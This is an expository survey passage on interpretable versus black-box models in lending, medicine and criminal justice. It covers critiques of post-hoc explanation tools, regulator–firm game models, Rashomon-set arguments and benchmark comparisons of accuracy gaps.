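A tool that finds some faults can make others harder to find if the team stops looking once it sees a clean explanation. "Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example. LIME explains how a model classifies an image by testing which patches matter, so it can't explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture has a sepia tint. LIME could miss the scanner quirk in the screening example for the same reason if the quirk changed the brightness of the entire scan.

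Crook and colleagues, who think Rudin underrates explanation tools, admit a weakness in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. These maps can leave out less important features, and one of those might indicate the patient's race or sex. They also describe a test of whether a map responds to the features that matter for the class the model predicts. A method called Grad-CAM passed the test, while another, Guided Backpropagation, failed. Developers can also measure directly how much a chosen concept, such as "female", affects a network's output, but they have to think of the concept first.

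Post-hoc explanations are probably most dangerous where people most want reassurance. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, people often turn to them to restore confidence when a model proves unstable in use, but the explanations may themselves add uncertainty.

Cinà and colleagues answer that every technology can fail and that users need training. They argue that many researchers misuse p-values, yet this is no reason to give up significance testing. But misused p-values have put many false findings into print, so the comparison supports their case less than they intend. Cinà and colleagues also advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible, which is most of what the critics ask for.

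### Judging a model by its results

A third view is that trust in a model should depend on its record of correct answers for the kind of people it will serve, rather than on readability or explanation. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Philosophers call this view reliabilism, and *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) treats it as a rival to both explanation tools and readable design.

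*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several authors think putting interpretability first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". The concern is for patients like the 50 in the screening example.

People who put validation first disagree about when explanations are needed. The strongest position in medicine is that doctors know too little about the causes of disease to insist on explanations, and that careful testing has often proved more reliable than a plausible theory. Its supporters also distrust readable models, because a doctor who can see a correlation may mistake it for a cause. A more conditional position, suited to science and engineering, is that a black box is acceptable when errors do little harm or when nothing else performs as well, but that people still need to understand questions such as why a bridge collapsed.

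Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) divide the uses of explanations differently. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their argument, explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single case, because the user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi also worries that people find explainable systems more trustworthy even when those systems are less accurate. On this view, developers and auditors would still use explanation tools, but clinicians would not use them when treating individual patients.

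Cinà and colleagues think this objection applies mainly to images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But if a tool highlights a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what glucose means and can judge whether it should affect the prediction.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept reliabilism for predictions but reject it for claims about how the world works. A lender whose model has a good record has grounds for believing its next prediction. But even a perfectly faithful explanation that lists credit utilisation as a factor doesn't show that paying down a card would make the borrower less likely to default. Showing that would require separate evidence, even if the model were a scorecard.

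If test results decide which model to use, explanation tools shouldn't change the choice. The health service compares the results and buys the network, and adding a saliency map doesn't alter what the network predicts. The important exception is when a doctor makes the final decision. The service should then test the doctor and the model together, because an explanation could make their joint results better or worse. *To explain or not to explain?* cites some experimental evidence suggesting that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. A readable model could even lead to better results in such a test despite its lower accuracy, if doctors ignored the network but acted on the model they understood.

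### What validation can miss

Critics reply that a test only shows how a model performs under the conditions tested. The newsgroup model scored 94 percent in testing but did worse on web pages. Rich Caruana and colleagues made a more troubling case well known. Models trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Such a model can pass a test on records from the same hospitals, but a hospital that used it to decide who needs intensive care would send home asthmatic patients whom that care had been saving.

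A defender of validation can correctly answer that nobody should have used the model for that decision, because nobody had validated it for that purpose. But somebody has to notice that the decision differs from the one the model was validated for, and seeing "asthma" listed as a protective factor is a good way to notice.

Rodu and Baiocchi (2023), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, call judging algorithms by their outputs alone "outcome reasoning", and argue that it doesn't suit a large class of prediction problems. Lending looks like one of them. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but it never learns whether the people it declined would have. It could monitor its model for years without seeing the errors that matter most to declined applicants.

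Cinà and colleagues note that medical trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can go out of date quickly. They therefore want explanations as well as trials, partly so that developers can discard an implausible model before testing it on people. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. The newsgroup case supports them, because testing on the web pages showed how badly the model failed and LIME helped locate the fault.

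Some auditors think the critics underrate outside testing. The blog post *black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), written by a professional algorithm auditor, rejects the academic claim that an auditor can't understand how a model handles strange inputs without access to its workings. An auditor with good data can try many strange inputs, but it is harder to test those nobody has imagined, such as data from a scanner that comes out next year.

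The need for explanations may depend on whether a person checks the model's output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

### If the tools vanished

If LIME, SHAP and similar tools stopped working, the critics' argument implies that lenders and others who must explain their decisions would look for interpretable models and find ones that predict about as well. Few borrowers would be worse off, and some would be better off because staff would catch more errors. Vendors of secret scores would not change what they do, because they don't depend on the tools.

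Defenders should expect many of the same lenders to make the same switch, but to predict less accurately and wrongly decline more people as a result. They would expect no readable substitute for models that handle images and text. Some teams would shelve those models, while others would use them without explanations and discover faults like the "Posting" one later, or not at all. If Madsen and colleagues are right about how firms buy models, many firms would also keep the models they have because they lack the staff to build others.

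If deployers could no longer rely on explanation tools, the validation-first view implies that they should keep their current models, because the test results would still rank the models in the same order. The exception is where the tools had been improving the decisions people made with the model. Supporters of this view might still expect nervous hospitals to switch to simpler models, and would regard the extra missed diagnoses as the result of a mistake. A widespread return to scorecards would therefore not settle the dispute without figures on how well the replacement models predicted.

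## Economic models of firms and regulators choosing model complexity

A hospital choosing a model for its own patients can weigh the extra diagnoses against the drawbacks of opacity. A financial regulator has a harder task because the lender builds the model and may have different goals. Economists describe this situation as a game in which each party does whatever best serves its stated goal. Such a game can show which facts would make an explained black box the better policy, though not how real regulators behave.

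### A regulator who sees only a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021, revised May 2024) models a game between a regulator and a firm such as a lender. The lender builds a function $f$ that predicts an applicant's probability of repayment from the applicant's characteristics $x$. It wants the function with the smallest average squared error, $f_L$. The regulator has its own ideal function, $f_R$, and wants $f$ to be as close to it as possible in average squared distance.

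The two ideals can differ because the regulator wants a smaller gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants, or because the regulator worries about recessions while the lender cares mostly about ordinary years.

The regulator can't examine the lender's whole function, either because it has too many parameters or because the lender wants to keep it secret. The regulator sees only what Blattner and colleagues call an explanation, a linear regression of the lender's predictions on a short list of variables. They use it to represent tools like SHAP, which also summarise a model incompletely. The regulator announces the coefficients it wants to see, and the lender may use any function whose regression matches them. The explanation therefore changes the model, unlike an ordinary post-hoc explanation.

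Their first proposition gives the function that the lender ends up using:

$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta_R + r_L(x)$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the variables in the summary and $\beta_R$ for the coefficients that the regulator demands. The remainder $r_L$ is the part of the lender's ideal function that the summary leaves out, and the lender keeps it unchanged. In a hiring version of the game, a company can see and dictate how a manager's algorithm treats college degrees. The algorithm can still penalise gaps in a résumé, which may be more common among women.

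### When a ban on complex models helps

The regulator first has to decide whether to allow complex functions at all. If it bans them, the lender must use a linear formula with a few variables, and the regulator can dictate every coefficient. If it allows them, it controls only the summary. Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the two sides disagree about the right predictions, the regulator does better by allowing complex functions if and only if

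$$\min_\beta E\big[(f_L - f_R - x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\big] < \min_\beta E\big[(f_R - x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\big]$$

The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has corrected as much as it can through the summary, which uses the variables $S_2$. The right side is what the regulator loses by approximating its own ideal with a simple formula in the variables $S_1$.

Their lending example has two yes-or-no characteristics: a past default and a home equity line of credit. The numbers here are invented, and the two characteristics are unrelated and don't interact. The regulator, thinking of a recession, wants a credit line to lower predicted repayment by 10 percentage points. The lender, thinking of all years together, would lower it by 4. If the regulator bans complex functions and permits only past default, the formula ignores credit lines and falls 10 points short of the reduction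 the regulator wants. If the regulator allows the lender's full function but inspects only its treatment of past default, the lender still lowers the prediction by 4 points for a credit line. That is only 6 points short, so the regulator should allow the complex function.

If the lender would instead *raise* predicted repayment by 4 points for a credit line, its function is 14 points from the regulator's ideal, and the ban is better. In this small example, the complex function is better than the ban only if the lender's adjustment has the same sign as the regulator's and is less than twice as large.

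The ban is also the better policy when the regulator's ideal function is simple. If a short formula can express $f_R$ exactly, the right side of the inequality is zero, and no complex function can do better. This is close to what Rudin believes about credit data, so the theorem doesn't refute her. Under the theorem, whether a ban is better depends on how much is lost by using a readable model, which is already disputed, and on the size of the conflict between lender and regulator.

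Blattner and colleagues find a stronger result when the two sides agree about how characteristics relate to outcomes and differ only in which people they care about. For example, a vendor might train a medical test on its own patients while the hospital cares about an older population. A fully flexible function can be right for both groups, so the vendor and the hospital have no conflict. A simple formula has to compromise between types of patient, and the two would choose different compromises. The result assumes that data are plentiful and that characteristics relate to outcomes in the same way in both groups. The scanner quirk in the screening example violates the second assumption.

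In this game, opacity does harm only by letting the lender pursue its own goal where the regulator isn't looking. The lender never works from corrupted records or mistyped forms and never misunderstands its own model, so the game leaves out the benefits that Rudin reports from reading a model during development. If the lender and regulator wanted the same thing, the regulator could never gain from a ban, however large the accuracy gap. This result follows from the assumptions, and someone who thinks the main danger is honest error should give it little weight.

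### Why the most informative summary is the wrong one

The regulator's second decision is which variables to inspect. It should choose those that best account for the *difference* between $f_L$ and $f_R$, even if they reveal less about the lender's predictions as a whole. Blattner and colleagues prove that it is generally inefficient to choose the variables that capture as much as possible of the lender's predictions. They call this approach the agnostic explainer and write that many existing tools use it.

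In the invented example, past defaults might account for most of the variation in scores, so the agnostic explainer would show how the lender treats them, which the two sides already agree about. A summary of how the lender treats credit lines would let the regulator demand the full 10-point reduction, which would end the disagreement. The general summary would be less useful, even though it would be more faithful to the model overall.

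For a regulator worried about group disparities, the difference between the two ideals has a known form:

$$f_R(x) = f_L(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\,\big(g(x) - \bar g\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the probability that someone with characteristics $x$ belongs to the majority group, $\bar g$ is the majority's share of all applicants, and $\lambda$ is the weight the regulator puts on the gap in average scores. The regulator would raise the scores of people whose records resemble those of minority applicants and lower other people's scores. It should therefore inspect the variables that best predict group membership, which may not be the ones that best predict default.

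This assumes that the regulator knows where the conflict lies. A regulator that suspects discrimination can look for it, but the targeted summary gives no particular help in finding faults that nobody has thought of. Finding such faults was one of the main reasons for having explanation tools.

### The credit card exercise

Blattner and colleagues then tried both policies on about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender uses boosted trees and 518 variables to predict whether a borrower will avoid default for 24 months. The researchers trained the models on 80 percent of the files and tested them on the rest. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and did not let the credit models use either. The detailed results below are from the July 2023 version of the paper.

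The simple policy limited the lender to a linear regression on five variables. The other policy let the lender keep the boosted trees but fixed the coefficients in a five-variable summary. The researchers then approved everyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85 percent.

| Model | Majority lead in approval rate (points) | Gap in average score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
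| Boosted trees, no rule | 4.55 | 0.101 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 0.046 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.062 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted summary, the approval gap almost disappears, and the trees still predict better than either five-variable formula. The agnostic summary relies on past credit problems, such as the percentage of accounts that had ever been delinquent. The targeted summary shares two of those five variables, and its others describe access to credit and its use, including the person's average card limit.

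The simple policy looks worse in the paper's introduction than in its table. Blattner and colleagues write in the introduction that it reduces the disparity "by only 1.0 percentage points". In the table, the regulator's preferred simple formula reduces the approval gap *to* 1.0 point, which is nearly as good as the trees with the agnostic summary. The trees' advantage in that comparison is mostly in their predictions.

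In a second exercise, the regulator cared only about errors in recessions, while the lender gave those errors a weight of 20 percent. The researchers added 50,000 people whose recent card applications had been unsuccessful and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in recessions. The targeted summary lowered the trees' error in recessions from 0.178 to 0.156. The agnostic summary did almost as well because past credit trouble also predicted who would be at risk.

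Blattner and colleagues present explained trees as better than simple models for both lenders and regulators. In the recession exercise, this depends on which simple model the trees replace. Under the lender's own weights, its average error is 0.131 with the targeted summary, compared with 0.142 with the simple formula the regulator would impose and 0.123 with the simple formula the lender would choose. A lender facing the full strength of the summary rule would therefore prefer a weak ban on complexity, if it could pick the formula.

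### How good the simple alternative was

The comparison also depends on what counts as simple. Five variables is very few for a credit model, and the FICO contest gave its entrants 23. In an appendix, Blattner and colleagues compare standard methods, which separates the effect of adding variables from that of using trees. The lender's five-variable formula had an error of 0.1103, compared with 0.0959 for an ordinary linear regression on all 518 variables and 0.0934 for boosted trees. So about 85 percent of the trees' improvement over the five-variable formula came from adding variables while keeping the model linear. On AUC, the full linear regression scored 0.860 and the trees 0.867.

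Nobody can comfortably read 518 coefficients, so this regression isn't interpretable either. But its performance suggests that the trees' ability to combine characteristics in complicated ways matters little on these data. A scorecard with 30 well-chosen variables, or an explainable boosting machine, might have come much closer to the trees than the five-variable formula did. The appendix doesn't include an explainable boosting machine in its comparison. A logistic regression that used only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, which is also lower than the five-variable formula's, although the formula behind the score may itself be secret.

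Blattner and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten and twenty variables and report that their conclusions held. This check is useful but limited, because they enlarged the summary along with the simple model, which also gave the regulator more control over the trees. This evidence suggests that banning everything beyond a very short formula would reduce accuracy considerably. It is much weaker evidence against requiring lenders to use the best readable model they can build.

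### Honest summaries and free inspections

The regulator in this game always gets a true summary, which comes from a regression on the lender's actual predictions for the actual population. The regulator also knows that population as well as the lender does. The result would not hold if the lender could submit one model and use another, or make its model behave differently under inspection. Researchers have shown that explanations can be manipulated.

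Even an honest lender might respond differently from the one in the game, because real lenders want profit, which depends heavily on applicants near the approval cutoff. The game's lender wants only accurate predictions, so it leaves the rest of its function unchanged when the regulator fixes the summary. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results when the regulator oversees approvals directly, but they prove the theorem only for scores and squared error.

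Their game also assumes that inspection requires no resources. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) adds the resources needed to check each kind of rule. A regulator can easily check that a function belongs to a fixed class of simple ones. Checking whether its disparities are acceptable given the training data may require those data and a lot of work. A regulator with few staff might therefore prefer a ban that is inefficient under the original theorem, although Gillis and colleagues emphasise the benefits of inspecting a trained model before it is deployed.

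The regulator could punish bad outcomes, such as excess defaults, instead of relying on explanations. But it would then sometimes punish a lender for defaults that were caused by a recession and that no model could have prevented. The regulator would also see outcomes only after some borrowers had been harmed. Blattner and colleagues think the best policy would use both explanations and penalties for outcomes, and they concede that such penalties may further reduce the need to restrict complexity.

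### Two firms that must explain themselves

Applicants have no active part in that game. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, study two firms that compete for customers who value explanations. A customer's benefit from a firm is

$$u = V + \theta q - p - t(1-\xi)\,|x - e|$$

The customer gets a basic value $V$ from the product, cares about its quality $q$ to the degree $\theta$, and pays the price $p$. The last term measures the customer's irritation at a poor explanation. It grows with the distance between the kind of explanation the customer wants, $x$, and the kind the firm gives, $e$. It shrinks as the level of explanation $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1, and $t$ sets how much the irritation matters. Each firm pays $\beta q^2$ for its quality. The firms first decide whether to offer explanations, if they have a choice,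 then set quality, and then set price.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a law requiring full explanations can leave everyone worse off, including customers. When two firms explain their decisions in different ways, each can charge more to customers who prefer its style. As the required level of explanation, $\xi$, rises, style matters less and the firms compete on price. If they offer equal quality, the price in the model is $t(1-\xi)$. Customers gain from both the lower price and the better explanation until the firms can no longer cover the cost of quality and leave the market. The harm comes entirely from firms leaving, so with $\beta$ and $t$ both equal to 1, it arises only when $\xi$ passes about 0.986 and the law requires almost complete explanation.

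It isn't clear that the firms would leave. At full explanation, the last term is zero for both, and customers compare only quality and price. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohammadi and colleagues find that two firms can both profit when one offers high quality, the other offers low quality, and customers choose between them according to their taste for quality. They rule this out under a full mandate when $\beta t$ exceeds 4/9. But when $\xi$ equals 1, $t$ no longer affects any customer's choice, and it is hard to see from the formula why its size should matter. The main result therefore looks doubtful even under the model's own assumptions.

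Their other results support regulation more than the title suggests. If the regulator sets the required level of explanation well, a mandate produces at least as much total welfare as letting each firm decide whether to explain, though no more when customers care little about explanations. Without regulation, firms with different styles may both choose less than full explanation, even though explaining costs them nothing in the model.

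That last assumption favors explanation, as does the assumption that every explanation is true. Mohammadi and colleagues also assume that a firm's quality doesn't depend on how much it explains, and they cite Rudin's view that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. The firms in their paper therefore never choose between an interpretable model and a black box. If Rudin is right about lending, a firm could meet a requirement to explain fully by switching to a scorecard, with little loss of accuracy. The paper addresses how much firms should have to explain and gives no reason to prefer either kind of model.

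They also leave out gaming, where applicants change their behaviour to suit the formula without becoming better borrowers. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) lists three conditions that make gaming a serious risk: people have strong reasons to do it, they can work out how inputs affect decisions, and the algorithm measures something other than the outcome it is meant to achieve. Credit scoring meets all three, according to the article, which recommends letting regulators inspect such an algorithm without disclosing its criteria to the people it governs. This resembles the private inspection that Blattner and colleagues describe, but it would be less useful to a declined applicant who wants to know what to change.

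### A rule short enough to say aloud

Walter Zhang, a professor at the Wharton School, takes right-to-explanation laws literally and asks what a firm would lose if it could target customers only with simple rules or decision trees. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, he gives the example of offering 10 percent off to anyone who lives in Philadelphia. He compares the firm's profit under such a rule with its profit under a black-box model, and uses the difference to estimate the law's cost to the firm. He expects firms to "take a hit to profitability" but gives no figure in the interview.

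A one-sentence rule is even more restrictive than the five-variable formula in the credit card exercise. The profit a firm loses by adopting such a rule is therefore a poor estimate of what it would lose with a good scorecard, and could be much larger. The comparison also omits a black box with an explanation tool, which some firms would try to use to satisfy the same law.

Zhang distinguishes the firm's loss from society's. When several firms compete, accurate targeting can help customers because the firms use it to offer better deals. A monopolist can use the same model to find out how much each customer will pay, in which case a ban on black boxes might move money back to customers. He adds that simple rules can discriminate more than a complex model, depending on the data.

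Zhang also considers firms that ignore the law. Regulators tend to pursue large companies, where a fine based on global revenue brings in the most money. A small firm may keep its black box without explaining anything if giving it up would cost more than the fine it risks. His estimate of the lost profit is meant partly for regulators, who could use it to set fines and inspection frequency high enough to make compliance worthwhile.

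## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Zhang's estimate of what a law costs a firm and the theorem about when a regulator should ban complex models both depend on how much less accurate an interpretable model is. In the made-up calculation, switching to boosted trees gained the lender 1 unit when SHAP worked as well as the lender believed. That total included 3 units from better predictions. Without them the switch would lose 2 units, so a tool that gets a complex model accepted has no benefit when the model is no more accurate than an interpretable one.

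Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. But in the same paper he pointed out that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the dilemma generally disappears when the Rashomon effect is large.

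### From many good models to a simple one

The formal definition comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The Rashomon set is

$$R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of models under consideration, $\hat L(f)$ is a model's average loss on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model with the smallest loss, and $\theta$ is the margin. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the best model gets 27 percent wrong, and $\theta$ is 0.01. The set contains every model in the class that gets at most 28 percent wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

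If a large, complicated class contains some simple models spread evenly through it, a large Rashomon set is likely to include at least one of them. Semenova and colleagues work out a case where the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 complex ones. If 1 percent of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99 percent chance that the best simple model performs nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1 percent are good, the same chance requires a sample of 5,156.

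The 2019 paper acknowledges that the random sample is artificial, and its measurements suggest that this version of the argument can't explain much. On real datasets, a "large" Rashomon ratio was around $10^{-37}$ percent. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models, far more than the number of short scorecards anyone could build from a credit file.

A better argument uses approximation. Suppose every good complex model has a simple model that makes similar predictions, and a small change in predictions causes only a small change in loss. Then each good complex model has a simple counterpart that is almost as good. If the Rashomon set is big enough to contain many very different complex models, it also contains many different simple ones. Rudin illustrates this with polynomials. A wiggly curve that fits well has smoother curves close to it, and if the Rashomon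 set extends far enough around the wiggly curve, some of the smoother ones may be simple enough to interpret.

The mathematics here is sound, but it assumes that a simple model lies close to every good complex one, which is already most of the conclusion. Whether that assumption holds depends on the data and the kind of simple model.

### Why noise helps

Two borrowers can have identical credit files, yet one may repay while the other loses a job and defaults. No model that uses only the files can predict both outcomes correctly. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that such randomness in outcomes is one reason Rashomon sets are so often large.

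Some arithmetic shows part of the effect. Suppose a complex model gets 10 percent of cases wrong and a simple one gets 15 percent wrong. If 20 percent of the outcomes are then flipped at random, the complex model is wrong on 10 percent of the unflipped cases and 90 percent of the flipped ones, or 26 percent overall. The simple model is wrong on 29 percent overall. The complex model's lead shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3 because the more accurate model is wrong more often on the flipped cases.

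The argument in the 2023 paper goes further and has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. In the example, the variance for the complex model rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models on data they held back, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
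4. In the simpler class a larger share of the models are good, so there is a better chance of finding one that is simpler still.

Semenova and colleagues checked several of these steps on real data. When they added noise to four datasets, shallower decision trees did best in cross-validation. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed more complex models. When they flipped up to 25 percent of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

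The amount of data also matters. In the bound behind the second step, the penalty for noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a bank with ten million loans has much less reason to choose a small model than a hospital with 500 patients. But the complex model's lead in the example shrinks regardless of sample size, which would help the simple model at the bank too.

### What the argument leaves open

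None of this proves that a given dataset has a good readable model. Semenova and colleagues write that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says that most real tabular datasets seem to show a large Rashomon effect, but that it is easy to construct cases where the Rashomon set is extremely small. The most direct of the 2019 theorems also depends on an uncheckable assumption about performance on all future cases.

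In these theorems, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class. A formula with 42 terms may qualify, though few people would call it readable. *How Simple Can It Get?*, discussed below, gives examples from finance.

The size of the margin $\theta$ also matters. In their 2019 experiments, Semenova and colleagues set it at 5 percentage points. They ran five common algorithms on 38 datasets and found that all five performed within about 5 points of each other where the Rashomon ratio was largest. A lender would not consider models 5 points apart equally accurate. On the FICO data, the four best models in the Duke comparison were less than 1 point apart.

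Two equally accurate models can still make different decisions about the same person. Two credit models that each get 27 percent of applicants wrong could disagree about as many as 54 percent of them, if they never made the same mistake. Real models probably share many more of their mistakes than that. But a lender that replaces its boosted trees with an equally accurate scorecard will still approve some applicants the trees would have declined and decline others they would have approved.

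Whether a team finds an accurate simple model also depends on the method it uses. Rudin thinks Breiman's B grade for decision trees reflected the weaknesses of CART, the tree-building method Breiman helped create in 1984, and that he mistook them for a limit on all decision trees. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer software can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can sometimes list every good one. A team that gets a poor tree from CART may therefore be wrong to conclude that its problem needs a black box, since another method might find a better tree.

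### What the benchmarks show

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a comparison of interpretable and complex models on nearly 100 benchmark datasets in areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. For almost 70 percent of the datasets, an analyst could have used an interpretable model, such as a few rules or a small linear formula, without losing accuracy.

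The article is based on the research paper *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility*, which measures performance by the F1 score. This score combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For each dataset, the researchers compared the best black box with the best white box (a readable model) trained directly on the data, and also with a white box trained to imitate the black box. The loss from using a white box was small on most datasets and very large on a few, so an average would describe hardly any of them well. A lender can't tell from the 70 percent figure which kind of dataset it has.

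The readable models in that study were mostly up against a strict idea of readability. Additive models such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM) can fit curves, and they do better. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reproduces AUC figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the toolkit that includes the EBM:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | EBM |
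|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

On the income data, a team that compared boosted trees only with logistic regression would report a gap of 0.020, but the gap disappears when an EBM is included. This fits Rudin's suggestion that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and interpretability because his simple models were linear formulas and CART trees.

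The table covers only three datasets, and its numbers come from the developers of the EBM. The heart disease scores are also unreliable. Logistic regression's score there varied by 0.030 between runs, and an EBM retrained with default settings in the 2025 paper scored 0.887 instead of 0.898. So the table supports the claim that EBMs can match boosted trees, but not that they generally beat them.

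The table also leaves out tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train on many tables and then apply to a new one. If noise limits what any model can gain, these models should add little accuracy on credit or recidivism data. Comparing them with carefully built EBMs on such data would be a good test of this theory, which could turn out to be wrong.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark and over 700,000 training runs. It tested nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets that required predicting a number, and seven on 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. Some methods, including the EBM, were in both groups. None was a black box, so the study ranks interpretable models against one another and doesn't measure the accuracy gap between them and black-box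 models. It also defines interpretable broadly enough to include k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases and has no formula to read.

Billa and colleagues found that EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical expression, came out ahead fairly consistently when the task was to predict a number. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would win. Loan default is usually a yes-or-no outcome, so a lender that tries only one readable method may pick a poor one for its data and overstate how much accuracy it must give up for readability. Trying several takes time, since the methods that search for the sparsest models were much slower to train.

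*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) proposes an additive model with a separate small neural network for each rating factor and for selected pairs of factors. An actuary can plot what each network has learned. The paper reports that the model outperformed both traditional and black-box methods in most of its comparisons. People who propose a method tend to tune it more carefully than its rivals, so this is better evidence that an additive model can compete with those methods than that it outperforms them.

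### Predicting rearrest

Recidivism prediction has high stakes and a noisy outcome. Whether someone is arrested again within two years depends partly on events after release, such as whether they find a job. In the 2023 experiments, noisier datasets such as COMPAS and FICO had more good trees than datasets where the outcome was easy to predict.

According to Laub and colleagues, a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues compared interpretable models with black boxes on recidivism and found that the interpretable ones could perform just as well. The three-rule model from Broward County is less relevant. It roughly tied with COMPAS, but no machine learning algorithm produced COMPAS, so the tie doesn't show that an interpretable model can be as accurate as boosted trees.

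How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up depends heavily on the kind of model. Rudin writes that she knows of no criminal justice model where a straight-line effect of age is appropriate, because risk falls with age and then levels off. If rearrest rates were 60, 40, 30, 26 and 24 percent at ages 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, with equal numbers of people at each age, the best-fitting straight line would predict about 53, 45, 36, 27 and 19 percent. A court that used these predictions and treated anyone above 35 percent as high risk would wrongly include the 40-year-olds, whose actual rate is 30 percent.

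A black box would fit the bend in the curve and predict more accurately than the straight line. So would an additive model, or a scorecard with a separate number of points for each age band. The three-rule model also treats age in bands. The loss of accuracy in this example comes from requiring a straight line, not from requiring a readable model.

Equal accuracy doesn't make any of the models good enough to use on people. The data record arrests, not offences, so if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, an interpretable model and a black box can both learn that pattern and score equally well.

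### Where the gap is large

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always contains a chair, so the label isn't random and a complex model can keep improving until it is nearly perfect. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. INSEAD Knowledge lists face detection, self-driving vehicles and image-based diagnosis as cases where a black box may be the only feasible option.

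Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Whether a patient will be alive in five years is about as noisy an outcome as loan default, but a model that predicts it from a scan still has pixels as inputs. Moving the scan slightly to the left changes most of the pixels without changing anything about the patient, and a model with one curve per pixel can't account for that. Rudin's own statement of the theory requires both enough noise and a class of simple models that can represent the complex ones sufficiently well. Image tasks can meet the first condition and still fail the second.

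Many interacting inputs cause a similar problem, even in tabular data. Semenova and colleagues list a bound on the error from replacing a smooth function of $d$ inputs with $N$ flat pieces, as a decision tree does. The bound is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes twice as many pieces with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten inputs that all interact. Nobody can read a tree of that size. This is a worst case, and real credit data seem to be far from it.

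An extreme example is an outcome that is "yes" whenever an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes", with every combination equally common. Knowing any nine of the inputs doesn't help predict the outcome. An additive model would have ten flat curves and predict 50 percent for everyone, while a large enough tree could be right every time. The rule is easy to state in a sentence but unreadable in the formats that people usually mean by "interpretable model".

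Rudin also writes that complex neural networks haven't made real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". This claim goes further than the evidence supports, since readable models were much less accurate than complex ones on a few benchmark datasets. A developer still has to measure the gap on their own data.

### Using a complex model to improve a simple one

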